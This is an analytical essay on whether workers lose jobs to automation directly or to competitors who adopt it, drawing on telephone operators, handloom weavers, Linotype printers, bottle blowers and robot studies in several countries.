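AT&T automated even though it had little competition to fear. By the early 1930s it served 79 per cent of American telephones, and in cities its companies were usually the only supplier. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace the company's decision to automate mainly to the way a telephone network grows.

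A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, or about half a million for 1,000 subscribers and 50 million for 10,000. In a big city, calls had to pass through more operators, who also had more exchanges and switchboard positions to learn, so the need for operators grew faster than the number of customers. According to one account from 1930, AT&T would soon need most of the young women in American cities if this continued. Mechanical switching was most valuable in the largest networks, and large cities tended to adopt it first. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had adopted it at least partly, compared with 7 per cent of those outside the largest 500.

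Regulation gave AT&T another reason to buy the equipment. Regulators set telephone rates to limit the company's return on its capital, so an expensive new exchange gave it grounds to request higher rates. According to newspaper reports that Feigenbaum and Gross collected, rates often went up after a cutover, in one case "because of added expense of the dial system". Customers also now did part of the operator's job, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year for each telephone. Cheaper telephone service therefore cannot explain the new jobs in offices and restaurants.

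But some of AT&T's rivals automated before it did. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the automatic exchange in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was a competitor's wife and was diverting his calls. AT&T's original patents expired in 1894, and some 6,000 independent telephone companies started up within three years. By 1907 they had about half the market, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Some of them installed automatic exchanges, mainly in rural areas and small towns, where it was hard to staff a switchboard day and night. An economist at the Richmond Fed says large producers usually adopt new technology first, but here the smaller companies did. AT&T's engineers studied the independents' exchanges closely, so AT&T may have automated partly in response to its rivals.

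The timing doesn't support this explanation, though. When the independents were strongest, AT&T tested automatic equipment, judged that it offered no real savings, and kept its operators. It installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, six years after a settlement with the government had in effect made it a regulated monopoly. Nor is there any sign that companies with dials had been taking much work from companies with operators. The number of operators in the telephone industry rose from 73,000 in 1910 to 135,000 in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, because the network was growing fast.

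In Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, the change to automatic exchanges also began by 1912 and took even longer than AT&T's, ending in 1976 in Britain and 1991 in Australia. Nobody knows whether more competition would have sped up AT&T, but Feigenbaum and Gross suspect it would have slowed the company down, since rivals sharing a city would each have had fewer customers to cover the cost of the equipment.

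Callers themselves used the new tool. Automatic switching "meant the customer was actually doing work", according to an expert quoted by the Richmond Fed. Telephone companies used newspapers, radio announcements, cinema previews and demonstrations to teach people to dial, and some customers resented having to do it. A caller who dialled a friend was not competing with the operator, just as a client who asks a chatbot for a draft is not competing with the freelancer who used to write it.

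### Typists, agents and the employer's decision

Critics of the saying agree that it misleads workers but give different reasons. In *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'*, Sangeet Paul Choudary, who writes about how AI changes the organisation of work, accepts that the saying is technically true but calls it "utterly useless". He thinks it makes people compare themselves with colleagues when the organisation around all of them may be changing.

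Choudary's main example is the typist. Revising a typewritten document could mean retyping all of it, so employers paid for speed and accuracy. When word processors arrived, he writes, typists expected to keep their jobs by learning to use them. But the machines made editing so easy that people all over the office began to type for themselves, and typing was no longer a full-time job. He concludes that the typists "weren't outcompeted by better typists."

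This account combines two changes that would have affected typists differently. The first is that typists had less to retype. Suppose a ten-page report goes through three drafts. A typist with a typewriter types 30 pages, while one with a word processor types 10 and then makes corrections. An office with the same number of reports would need perhaps half as many typists and would presumably keep those who could use the new machine, as the saying predicts. The second change is that the manager who wrote the report also types it, which leaves even a typist who is expert with the word processor nothing to type.

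Choudary's view that the second change was decisive is plausible, but he gives no figures for how many typists lost their jobs, when they lost them, or what they did next. A fall in the total number of typists would not prove him right, since both changes would reduce it. Comparing typists who had trained on word processors with those who had not would be a better test. If both groups lost their jobs at similar rates, learning the tool did not help. Without such a comparison, the typists are a much weaker case than the telephone operators. The census figures on telephone cities cover an earlier period, when typing was a growing trade that employed women who might otherwise have worked at a switchboard.

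Another of Choudary's examples fits the saying better than he allows. He writes that a docker who feared being replaced by a crane might find that container shipping had made the whole port obsolete, as it did in Liverpool while Singapore prospered. But if Liverpool lost trade to ports better suited to containers, its dockers did lose their work to competitors with the new technology, even though learning to drive a crane would not have helped them.

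Harys Dalvi (2025) argues in *Someone using AI won't take your job. AI will* that AI agents, which carry out a whole piece of work with little supervision, will compete with people for jobs. Companies may want more code as it gets cheaper, but Dalvi expects agents to write the extra code. Dalvi also argues that skill with AI will not protect anyone for long, because everyone has access to the same tools and can ask the tools how to use them.

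Treating agents as competitors adds less to the argument than it seems to. An employer compares an agent's cost with a worker's, exactly as in the task model; the agent itself does not look for work or undercut anybody. Agents would differ from earlier technologies in the range of tasks they could do. The dial replaced one part of an operator's job, and the remaining operators did the rest. An agent that could handle every task in a job, including new ones, would weaken both the productivity effect and the reinstatement effect, because the extra work would go to more agents. Dalvi conceded in May 2025 that agents were imperfect, sometimes needed human input and were not widely available, though they now are. He still advises people to use AI for as much as 90 per cent of their work, provided they do the rest far better than it can.

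In *AI did not take your job*, Freese (2026) objects both to the claim that "AI will take your job" and to the popular reply that someone using AI will. Freese points out that AI does not fire anyone. Somebody decides to give the work to a machine or to fewer people. The first claim leaves that person out, and Freese considers the reply worse because it supplies "a second worker we can blame". An older colleague or a parent with no time to retrain then seems to be at fault, and nobody examines the employer's decision. Freese accepts that learning AI may help someone survive the next round of cuts, but says it does not explain why there have to be cuts.

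This argument is about responsibility, and its strength depends on how much choice the employer had. AT&T had plenty, because its regional managers decided when to convert each exchange. They converted Lowell later than Lawrence, so Lowell's operators kept their switchboards fourteen years longer. A wheat farmer on the treadmill has much less choice, and one who refuses on principle to buy a labour-saving machine may still lose the farm, only more slowly.

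### Who counts as "someone using AI"

Defenders of the saying can answer that somebody always directs the tool. AT&T's engineers planned the dial exchanges, technicians maintained them and callers operated them. Managers used the word processors that made typists unnecessary. Even an AI agent works on a task that a person gave it.

All of this is true, but it doesn't help the worker much. Feigenbaum and Gross report that after a cutover, the local telephone company employed nearly 50 per cent fewer operators. It took on more mechanics, electrical engineers, clerks and managers, but its total staff fell by about 30 per cent. In a sense, people who worked with the new equipment did replace operators, but there were far fewer of them, and the technicians were nearly all men. If "someone" in the saying can also mean a manager or a customer, its defenders and critics agree about what happened.

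They still disagree about whether the displaced worker could have been that person. The answer depends largely on how much the result varies with the person using the tool. A telephone call connects equally well whoever dials, so no one could earn a living by being better at dialling. If a translator with an AI system produces much better work than the client could with the same system, the client has a reason to keep paying, and translators who use AI may well take work from those who don't. If the client can get nearly the same result without a translator, translators lose the work whether or not they use AI. Dalvi expects the second outcome when he says that everyone has the same tools and can ask them for lessons.

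## Whether displaced workers could run the new machines

The advice to "learn the tool" helps only workers who can get access to the tool and find someone to pay them for using it. Telephone operators had no such job to move into, because callers did the dialling. The machines introduced in spinning, weaving, printing and glass blowing still needed people to run them, at least at first, but only some of the existing workers got those jobs.

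### A machine for the cottage and a machine for the mill

Two inventions changed cotton spinning in Britain around 1770. The spinning jenny let one person spin several threads at once by turning a wheel, and it fitted in a cottage. The water frame, which Richard Arkwright patented in 1769, drew out the cotton with rollers and ran on water power, so it needed a mill. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, quote a historian of the industry who wrote in 1904 that the jenny "simply multiplied human hands", while the water frame replaced human skill. They also quote cotton spinners who had complained to Parliament by 1780 that, while the jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor", the patent machines were mostly in the hands of the rich.

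A woman who spun at home could use a jenny to outproduce a neighbour with an ordinary wheel, as the saying recommends, but this protected her only briefly. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton. Samuel Crompton's mule, a later spinning machine, cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. These machines were expensive and stood in factories whose owners decided who could use them, so a household that had kept up by getting a jenny had no similar way to keep up with the mules.

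Whether the spinners found other work depended on where they lived. In the cotton districts, cheap yarn created a great deal of work for weavers, and many former spinners took it up. Elsewhere there was often no other work. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, quotes the journalist William Cobbett, who visited the Cotswolds in the 1820s and found villages that had lost their work spinning wool for the blanket makers of Witney. The women and girls there had become a "surplus" population.

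### Who ran the power looms

Handloom weavers worked in their cottages for a manufacturer who supplied the yarn, collected the cloth and paid by the piece. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on it without making a profit. William Horrocks of Stockport was using a power loom commercially by about 1803. Allen estimates that power looms wove 5 per cent of British cotton cloth in about 1815 and 95 per cent in about 1845. The table gives his estimates for selected years.

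| Year | Cloth woven by power (%) | Power looms | Handloom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 0 | none | 37,000 |
| 1806 | 0 | hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1812 | 1 | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10 | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55 | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95 | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100 | 400,000 | 10,000 |

A weaver might have saved up for a power loom, which cost £16 10s, or about four months' pay at the rates of 1806. But the loom needed a steam engine, and the smallest efficient engine drove a hundred looms. In Allen's model, such a mill cost £4,531, including the building and other machinery, or about ninety years of a weaver's pay. Small owners could sometimes share an engine. In Coventry in the 1850s, silk-ribbon weavers had power looms in their own cottages, driven by a central engine, though this cost more than putting the looms in a factory.

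Weavers could still have gone to work in somebody else's mill, but early mill owners had good reason not to hire them. Horrocks's loom averaged 35 picks a minute (a pick is one pass of the shuttle across the cloth), while a good handloom weaver averaged 65. According to Allen, the loom could compete because mills ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, a new machine for preparing the yarn let one person tend two looms, and the people tending them were women, who earned about 11 shillings (132 pence) a week.

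The first power looms were worth running only because the women who operated them were paid less than handloom weavers usually earned. From 1800 to 1817 a standard piece of printing cloth sold for about 300 pence, and a power loom running at 35 picks a minute could only just produce it for that. On Allen's figures, paying the operator the 240 pence a week that a handloom weaver earned in 1806 would have added roughly 30 pence to the cost of each piece, and the loom would have lost money.

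Few weavers would have wanted the job at that stage, because handloom weaving paid twice as much as factory work. By 1820 factory workers in cotton averaged 124 pence a week and handloom weavers only 99, yet the number of handloom weavers was still rising. Historians have often attributed this to pride. E. P. Thompson, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, described how a family at home could work together, talk and sing, and eat when it chose. To enter the mill, in his account, was to "fall in status" and become somebody's servant.

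Thompson was probably right about how weavers felt, but in 1820 there were only about 11,000 factory jobs in weaving, or one for every 22 handloom weavers. Mill owners also preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control, and contemporaries reported that owners agreed among themselves not to hire anyone who had left another local mill. By 1845 there were 225,000 power looms, but at two looms per worker they still needed only about 110,000 people, less than half the number of handloom weavers in 1820.

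Young weavers found it easier to leave the trade. *The Industrial Revolution*, a British economic history, quotes an official who investigated the trade in 1840 and believed the young men were either earning better wages or leaving. He thought the most pity was due to the old weavers, who had stayed on hoping for better times and now had failing sight and barely the strength to throw the shuttle.

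The weavers lost their work to competing firms that used a better tool. The saying is therefore right about the cause, but its advice would have been useless to most of the weavers.

### Why weavers' pay fell before the power loom spread

Weavers' wages fell steeply before power looms wove much of the cloth, which doesn't fit the usual story that the power loom ruined weavers from the start. Acemoglu and Johnson report that weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. In money, their weekly earnings fell from 240 pence to 99. In 1820 people still wove nine-tenths of the cloth by hand. Acemoglu and Johnson's averages for the whole cotton industry imply that weavers earned roughly 165 pence a week in 1815, so about half of the fall had happened by the time power looms wove a twentieth of the cloth.

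Spartacus Educational's *Handloom Weavers* blames the power loom for the fall in pay and mentions that over 130,000 people signed a petition for a minimum wage in 1807. Britain had only some hundreds of power looms that year. By contrast, *The Industrial Revolution* argues that machinery cannot have caused the weavers' distress at the time of their great strike of 1813, because the power loom was still at an early stage.

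A better explanation for the early years is that too many people had become weavers. Their number grew by 30 per cent between 1806 and 1820 while their pay collapsed, as one would expect if the number of weavers was growing faster than orders for cloth. If machines had been taking the work, the number of weavers should have fallen or at least stopped growing. Weaving plain cotton was easy to learn and a handloom was cheap. Cottontown, a local-history site, describes how high wages drew people into weaving the simpler cloths until there was too much competition. Irish immigrants added to the numbers in the west of Scotland, according to *The Industrial Revolution*.

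Some of the fall in weavers' pay was also a return to normal. In 1768 a Manchester weaver earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. Then machine-spun yarn made weavers scarce, and Allen calculates that from 1793 to 1817 they earned on average 93 per cent more than they would have at that ratio. Losing that premium would by itself have cut their pay by nearly half.

The weavers' employers also faced hard competition. A witness from the Bolton area told Parliament in 1808 that new firms were selling cloth for less than it cost them, which forced established manufacturers to lower wages. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, three to five of the new firms went bankrupt each year. The weavers could do little to resist the wage cuts because they worked in scattered cottages and organising a strike was a crime. The strike of 1813 ended with strikers in prison, and the state made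 no further attempts to regulate wages.

Manufacturers could threaten to install power looms before the looms wove much cloth, but the threat put little pressure on wages at first, because early looms barely broke even when weavers were expensive and lost money as soon as weavers became cheap. Allen estimates that if weavers had earned only 70 per cent of a labourer's wage, a power loom would have needed a speed of about 70 picks a minute to compete. Looms reached that speed only shortly before 1822, which made the threat credible. They reached about 100 picks a minute by 1836, and the number of handloom weavers fell from 227,000 in 1832 to 60,000 in 1845. Overcrowding therefore probably caused most of the early fall in pay, while the power loom prevented any recovery and then eliminated the jobs.

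Low pay kept some handlooms in use. In Ulster, power looms could have woven linen in the 1840s with small changes, but weavers there cost about a shilling a day and manufacturers saw no gain in replacing them. Manufacturers began to buy power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had pushed wages up. Displaced weavers could also hurt workers in a trade that had not yet mechanised. Cotton weavers who had lost their work crowded into linen, and *The Industrial Revolution* reports that linen weavers were suffering from this competition before anyone had applied the power loom to linen.

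The weavers' troubles may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the time. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor". Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying that his opinion had changed considerably, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress is the most likely reason, since Ricardo had joined a parliamentary committee on poor relief in 1819, but they concede that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind. Ricardo was right that machines can reduce the demand for labour, and the power loom later did so among handloom weavers, but by 1821 it had caused little of the distress he may have blamed on it.

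### Printers who got the machine

American printers had a much better experience. Until the late 1880s they set type much as printers had in the sixteenth century, with a compositor picking each metal letter out of a case by hand. The Linotype replaced this with a keyboard and cast each line of text as a single piece of metal. *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (Barnett, 1926) includes a 1904 study of its effect on the trade. One operator could set about as much in an hour as four hand compositors. By January 1904 about 7,500 Linotypes were in use in the United States and Canada, many of them for more than one shift a day, and Barnett estimated that they did the work of 36,000 hand compositors.

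Far fewer people lost their jobs. In 15 New York offices that had installed 293 machines by 1895, the number of printers fell from 1,512 to 968, a loss of fewer than two jobs per machine. The years 1894 to 1896 were hard everywhere, partly because of a depression. After 1897, growing demand more than made up for the labour the machines saved, and newspapers that installed Linotypes around 1895 generally employed as many printers by 1900 as they had before.

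Newspaper owners competed by using the cheaper typesetting to print bigger papers. In book and general printing, competition passed most of the saving on to customers. A trade journal complained in 1896 that printing firms "foolishly give to the public" the gains from the machine, and guessed that fewer than one in ten was making more profit than before. As in Cochrane's treadmill, competition took away most of the adopters' gains, but here the market grew.

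Machine operators earned about as much in an eight-hour day as hand compositors had in ten hours. In the ten largest American cities, a hand compositor on day work made about 40 cents an hour in 1891, while union rates for machine operators averaged 51 cents in 1904. But operators agreed that the speed made the work far more exhausting.

In 1888, when fewer than 100 typesetting machines were in operation, the International Typographical Union recommended that its branches recognise them and try to have union members run them at the same pay as hand compositors. A year later it ruled that only trained printers could run them. Many members were reluctant to learn, and in 1890 the union had to urge them to do so. Local branches agreed to lower wages for learners, persuaded most employers to retrain their existing staff, and in several cities bought or rented machines for members to practise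 on. The union also kept apprentices off the machines until the last few weeks of their training, to keep the places for displaced compositors, who found it harder to adapt.

Most of the unemployed were older men who had spent their lives setting plain text and could not work the machine's keyboard fast enough. Some moved to small towns that had no machines yet, and others left printing. A few formed partnerships and sold hand-set type at cut prices, though the union's president warned that competing with the machine would mean pay cuts of 40 to 60 per cent. The saying was accurate for these men, because they had to learn the machine or leave the trade, while colleagues who learned it kept working.

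Samuel Gompers, who led the American Federation of Labor, credited the union with this outcome. An organiser in the federation said that without the union, typists would have been running the machines. Barnett disagreed, and his evidence is good. Offices without a union were free to hire anyone, but they nearly always hired printers, as did employers in other countries. Offices in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up.

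Printers were worth their wages because their knowledge carried over to the Linotype, and because the machine was expensive to keep whether its operator was fast or slow. If, for example, the machine costs 4 a day in interest, rent and power, a printer who earns 4 a day and sets 40 columns produces them for 0.20 each. An untrained operator who earns 2 a day and sets 25 columns produces them for 0.24 each, so the printer costs less per column despite earning twice as much. On this view, the union's main achievement was to give its members time to show they were worth their wages, and to ensure that those already in the trade got the first chance to run the machines.

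Unions could more easily resist machines that offered smaller savings. Earlier typesetting machines were profitable only if youths or women sorted the used type at low wages. The London Society of Compositors never allowed this, and History of Information's *Why Linotype Succeeded* reports that such machines were therefore rare in London, although some provincial newspapers used them.

### Bottle blowers who did not

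American bottle blowers fared worse than the printers, even though they had at least as much bargaining power. Wheeler (1911) recalled in *The Passing of the Glass Blower* that for more than a generation the bottle blower had been the "aristocrat" of labour, with a compact and powerful union.

The blowers coped well with their first machines. From 1898 manufacturers installed semi-automatic machines for jars and other wide-mouthed containers, which still needed skilled men to gather and press the molten glass. The blowers' union accepted the machines and asked for the jobs on them. Few blowers took these jobs, partly because they paid only about half as much at first and partly because other work was plentiful. Bottle sales were growing quickly, for reasons that had little to do with price, and the number of hand blowers rose from about 6,000 in 1897 to 9,000 in 1905.

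The next machine, invented by Michael Owens, a bottle blower by trade, sucked up the glass and made the bottle without skilled help. In 1906 the labour for a gross (144) of pint beer bottles cost 10 cents on the Owens machine and $1.47 by hand. The machine's attendants earned 20 cents an hour, while blowers made around seven dollars a day. By 1917 one machine could do the work of 54 blowers.

The union did not ask for the attendants' jobs as a general policy. These jobs were too few to matter, and a blower's skill added nothing, because the machine ran at the same speed whoever watched it. Most employers could not have saved their blowers by buying the machine, since its owners licensed it only to selected manufacturers. The union agreed to cut piece rates by up to 20 per cent in 1909, and again in 1912, to help the firms that still made bottles by hand. Barnett found that this made little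 difference. By 1924 about 1,000 hand blowers were left, and they earned about the same in dollars as in 1907, while most American workers' wages had more than doubled.

Barnett also studied the stone planer, a machine that cut building stone, and compared all four cases. The table summarises his comparison.

| Machine | Handworkers matched by one operator | Who ran it | Output of the trade | Skilled handworkers |
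|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | 4 | Mostly hand compositors | Grew, partly because costs fell | Few displaced after the first years |
| Semi-automatic bottle machine | 4 | Skilled glass workers, including some blowers | Grew, mostly for other reasons | Few displaced |
| Stone planer | 8 | Few stonecutters | Did not grow | About half displaced |
| Owens bottle machine | 18 | Unskilled attendants | Grew, mostly for other reasons | Most displaced |

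Barnett concluded that the machine and the market mostly decided whether displaced workers could run the new machines, and that unions could change this only within narrow limits. The bottle blowers' experience supports his conclusion, though four cases cannot prove it. Their union pressed for the operators' jobs on the first machine but not on the second, the Owens machine, largely because there were so few jobs on it.

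Some glass workers learned to run the new machines, as the saying advises, and still lost their jobs. By 1917 about 2,000 people were running semi-automatic machines, and they earned slightly more than hand blowers. Manufacturers then introduced devices that fed the glass automatically. By 1924 only about a third of the machine operators had found work minding these devices, at lower pay, and a few hundred still had their old jobs. For the rest, learning the semi-automatic machines had provided some useful extra years of work, but not a job with the automatic feeders.

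### AI subscriptions and the older machines

An AI subscription is closer in cost to the spinning jenny than to the power loom. A basic one costs less a month than most professionals in rich countries earn in a day, and a freelance translator can use it at home. But an employee who wants to automate part of a company's work may also need access to its files, customer records and software, which the employer controls. Cheap AI tools may also be followed by expensive ones, as the jenny was.

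When a tool is cheap, newcomers can buy it too. Handlooms were cheap and plain weaving was easy to learn, so many people took it up, and pay fell a long way before the power loom had much effect. If AI lets beginners produce passable translations, there may be too many translators even if all the experienced ones learn to use it.

Whether skill carries over depends on the work. An experienced lawyer may spot an error in an AI-drafted contract that a beginner would miss, much as a printer's knowledge made a better Linotype operator. But printers were worth double pay partly because a slow operator wasted an expensive machine. If the machine in the earlier example cost nothing to keep, the printer's columns would cost 0.10 each and the untrained operator's 0.08, and the employer would hire the untrained operator. An AI subscription is cheap, so an employer loses little by giving it to somebody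 slower, and experienced workers have to earn their higher pay through better work or by avoiding mistakes that cost the employer more than their wages.

Few people who use AI at work have a union as strong as the printers' union. In 1904, more than nine in ten of the American typesetting-machine operators in the union's survey were members, so it could negotiate paid time to learn and first claim on the new jobs. Freelancers have to find their own time to learn AI. Acemoglu and Johnson add that employers can use AI to monitor staff more closely, which would further weaken workers' bargaining position. They think developers could choose instead to build AI that gives workers better information for solving problems.

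A growing market helps displaced workers only if the extra work still needs them. Printing still needed them because bigger newspapers required more Linotypes, and each one needed a printer to operate it. American bottle output roughly doubled between 1905 and 1917, but the number of skilled bottle makers fell from 10,000 to 4,000 because unskilled attendants could tend the machines that made the extra bottles.

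## Whether jobs are lost at the firms that automate or at their competitors

If workers lose their jobs mainly through competition, the losses should occur at firms that did not buy the new machine, whereas direct displacement by the machine should cause losses at the firms that did. Economists can check this for industrial robots, because customs, tax and survey records show which firms bought them.

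### Robots in French factories

The best-known test is *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020), which covers French manufacturing from 2010 to 2015. It identifies robot buyers from a government survey, robot suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files. Of 55,390 firms, only 598 (about 1 per cent) bought robots, but they employed 20 per cent of manufacturing workers, because most were large for their industry. Twelve of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 workers bought robots, compared with 37 of the 34,280 firms with ten workers or fewer.

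Over the five years, total hours worked at firms that bought robots grew by 10.9 per cent relative to hours at comparable firms that did not. Their output grew even faster, and those that exported seem to have cut their prices by between 1 and 6 per cent. The adopter in the earlier cost example behaves the same way.

To see what happened to those rivals, Acemoglu and his co-authors measured how far each firm's markets overlapped with those of robot buyers. For each industry a firm sold in, they multiplied that industry's share of the firm's sales by the share of the industry's sales made by other firms with robots, then added up the results. Suppose a firm makes 70 per cent of its sales in car parts, where other firms with robots have 40 per cent of the market, and 30 per cent in garden tools, where they have 10 per cent. Its exposure to competitors' robots is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 31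 per cent.

The study compared firms with the same main industry but different sidelines, so that a slump in a whole industry would not distort the result. Each 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a 2.5 per cent fall in a firm's employment, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 4.6 per cent. Non-adopters that sell only in the same single industry all have the same exposure, so the estimate depends heavily on firms that sell in several. The estimate is also based only on overlap between markets, and cannot trace a particular order from one firm to another.

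The study's most quoted figure is that a 20-point rise in robot adoption was associated with a 3.2 per cent fall in employment across the whole industry, including the adopters, not just at their competitors. In an industry with 1,000 jobs, the estimates imply that adopters add 7 jobs through their own robots, while competition from firms with robots removes 39, for a net loss of 32. A few of the 39 are at adopters that compete with other adopters. The gain is only 7 because this calculation gives large firms more weight, and large adopters grew much less than 10.9 per cent.

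Where the jobs were lost therefore supports the competition argument. MIT News' *Robots help some firms, even while workers across industries struggle* quotes Acemoglu as saying that early adopters expand "at the expense of their competitors whose costs are not going down". But firms with robots added only 7 jobs for every 39 that competition removed. Competition largely determined which firms' workers lost their jobs, and most of those jobs did not reappear elsewhere in the industry because robots did much of the extra work that customers brought to the adopters. The calculation leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries.

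### Spain, the Netherlands and the United States

Other countries show a similar pattern. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers that has included questions on robot use since 1990. Among almost 100 firms followed throughout, those that had adopted robots by 1998 increased their jobs by more than 50 per cent between 1998 and 2016, while those that never did cut theirs by more than 20 per cent.

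Much of this gap has other causes. The Spanish firms that went on to buy robots were already more productive, produced more and were more likely to export. After Koch and his co-authors reweighted the sample to make adopters and non-adopters more alike before adoption, the job gain at adopters was about 10 per cent. Non-adopters lost about 10 per cent of their jobs when the share of their industry's sales made by firms with robots rose from zero to half. That is about 2 per cent for each 10 percentage points, close to the French estimate. Non-adopters were also more likely to close, and when one did, all its workers lost their jobs, including any who could have learned to run a robot.

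Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, found the same at Dutch industrial firms between 2009 and 2020. They also took more care to rule out other changes in an industry as the cause of harm to non-adopters. They used only the part of Dutch robot adoption predictable from the spread of robots in the same industries in South Korea and Taiwan five years earlier. Firms facing more competition from adopters, measured this way, still cut hours.

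American factories seem to follow the pattern too. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025), in *Robots and Work*, report that employment rose by 15 per cent at plants that adopted robots, compared with similar plants that did not, and that employment fell at the non-adopters. The second finding makes the first harder to interpret. Suppose two plants have 100 workers each. One buys robots, takes orders from the other and grows to 105 workers, and the other shrinks to 90. The plant with robots does better by 15 percentage points, although the two plants together have lost five jobs.

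### Firms that were growing anyway

Growing firms are also more likely to buy machines. Suppose a parts maker with 100 workers wins a contract from a rival and would need 130 workers to fulfil it without robots. It buys robots and hires only 10 people. In the statistics, a firm that bought robots grew by 10 per cent while a competitor without them shrank. But the robots prevented 20 hires, and the rival cut jobs because it lost the contract, for reasons unrelated to robots. This selection effect makes robots look better for employment at the firms that adopt them than they are, and it can make business stealing look bigger than it is.

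Dutch data suggest that this matters. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) studied 35,567 private-sector firms outside finance from 2000 to 2016. It measured automation by firms' spending on outside automation services, which paid for things like self-service check-outs, warehouse systems and automated customer service. A firm counted as automating in any year when this spending, as a share of its costs, was at least three times the usual level for that firm.

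Firms that automated at some point grew about 2 per cent a year faster than firms that never did. But when Bessen and his co-authors looked only at the automating firms, they found that employment grew more slowly after automation and even seemed to shrink. They call this comparison descriptive, but it is consistent with successful firms choosing to automate and automation then reducing their hiring. They also cite work by Bonfiglioli and co-authors in which employment at adopters fell once the method controlled more fully for selection.

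Selection is a less convincing explanation for the losses at competitors. Koch and colleagues compared industries as robots spread over 27 years, and the Dutch study predicted robot use from what happened in Asia. A lucky contract at one firm would not affect either result much.

### A more favourable result from France

Another large French study, *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2020), found that investment in machinery raised employment even across whole industries. It used data from 1995 to 2017 and covered a broad range of equipment, including robots, conveyor systems and computer-controlled machine tools.

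Aghion and his co-authors dealt with selection by looking at the firms that supplied the machines. French manufacturers tend to keep buying from the same foreign suppliers. If one supplier becomes more productive, its existing French customers get cheaper or better machines, for reasons that have little to do with their own sales. The researchers inferred which suppliers were improving from their growing market shares elsewhere in Europe. A manufacturer that used 10 per cent more automation as a result employed about 3.7 per cent more people, and its competitors' employment fell. Across an industry as a whole, 10 per cent more automation was associated with about 9 per cent more jobs.

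| Study | Machines | Jobs at adopters | Jobs at competitors | Jobs in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, France | Robots | +10.9% (hours) | −2.5% per 10 points of exposure | −3.2% |
| Koch and colleagues, Spain | Robots | About +10% | −10% when robot firms have half of sales | No figure |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, Netherlands | Robots | +4.3% (hours) | −6% (hours) for a typical difference in exposure* | No figure |
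| Adrianto and colleagues, United States | Robots | +15% relative to non-adopters | Fell | No figure |
| Aghion and colleagues, France | Many kinds | Rose | Fell | Rose, but only where imports compete |

\* One standard deviation, a standard measure of how much firms differ.

Every study that looked for losses at competitors found them. The studies disagree on whether the adopters' gains make up for those losses, and foreign trade may explain part of the disagreement. Aghion and colleagues found that industry employment rose only where French firms faced strong competition from imports, with no significant effect in more sheltered industries. If a French furniture maker buys machines and wins orders from an Italian firm, the French figures include the new jobs but not the lost ones. If it wins the orders from another French firm, they include both. On this reading, France gains jobs, but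 competition still displaces workers abroad. The foreign losses are an inference, though, since the data cover only French firms.

The type of machine may also matter, because a computer-controlled lathe still needs a machinist, while a welding robot does the welder's work. Spanish data complicate this explanation. In the 2019 version of their study, Koch and colleagues compared robots with computer-controlled machine tools and computer-assisted design. Only robots clearly reduced labour's share of costs, yet the firms that adopted robots also added the most jobs. A firm can therefore buy a machine that replaces a lot of labour and still hire more people, if the machine helps it win enough business.

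None of this fully reconciles the two French studies, which cover overlapping years. The safest conclusion is that firms that automate take business from competitors, and that the effect on total employment depends on the type of machine and on how much of that business comes from foreign competitors.

### Workers who lose out at growing firms

A firm can displace some of its workers even when its total employment does not fall. In the French robot study, production workers became a slightly smaller share of the adopters' workforce, but it is unclear whether their number rose or fell. The estimate is a rise of 4.6 per cent if all firms count equally and a fall of 8.4 per cent if larger firms count for more, and neither differs reliably from zero. The Spanish study found no job losses at adopters in any group of workers, including the low-skilled.

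Counts like these cannot show whether the people who worked at a firm before it automated are still there. Bessen and colleagues followed individual workers who had been with a firm for at least three years when it automated, and compared them with workers on similar pay in the same sector whose firms automated at least five years later. Because the firms in both groups all eventually automated, the comparison largely avoids the problem that firms that automate grow faster than those that don't.

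Automation made these workers more likely to leave. By the fifth year, 12.5 per cent of those still at the firm left, compared with 8.8 per cent in the comparison group. Over five years, the average worker lost about 10 per cent of a year's pay, or some €4,000. The published version of *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* gives a loss of 9 per cent. Nearly all of the loss came from time without work, about 13 extra days per worker, and unemployment and other benefits offset only 15 per cent of it. Some older workers retired early. Daily pay for those who had work hardly changed.

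Many of these workers ended up worse off even though they worked at firms with the new technology, not at competitors without it. The data do not record their occupations, so it is impossible to tell whether a machine took over their work or the firm replaced them with people better suited to the new system. The second would be displacement through competition, but between workers within a firm rather than between firms.

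Bessen and colleagues also report in the 2025 version that existing workers suffered no such losses when their firms invested in computers instead of automation. Computers of that period usually needed an employee to operate them, whereas customers operate self-service check-outs themselves. Jensen Huang drew a similar distinction between older information technology and AI.

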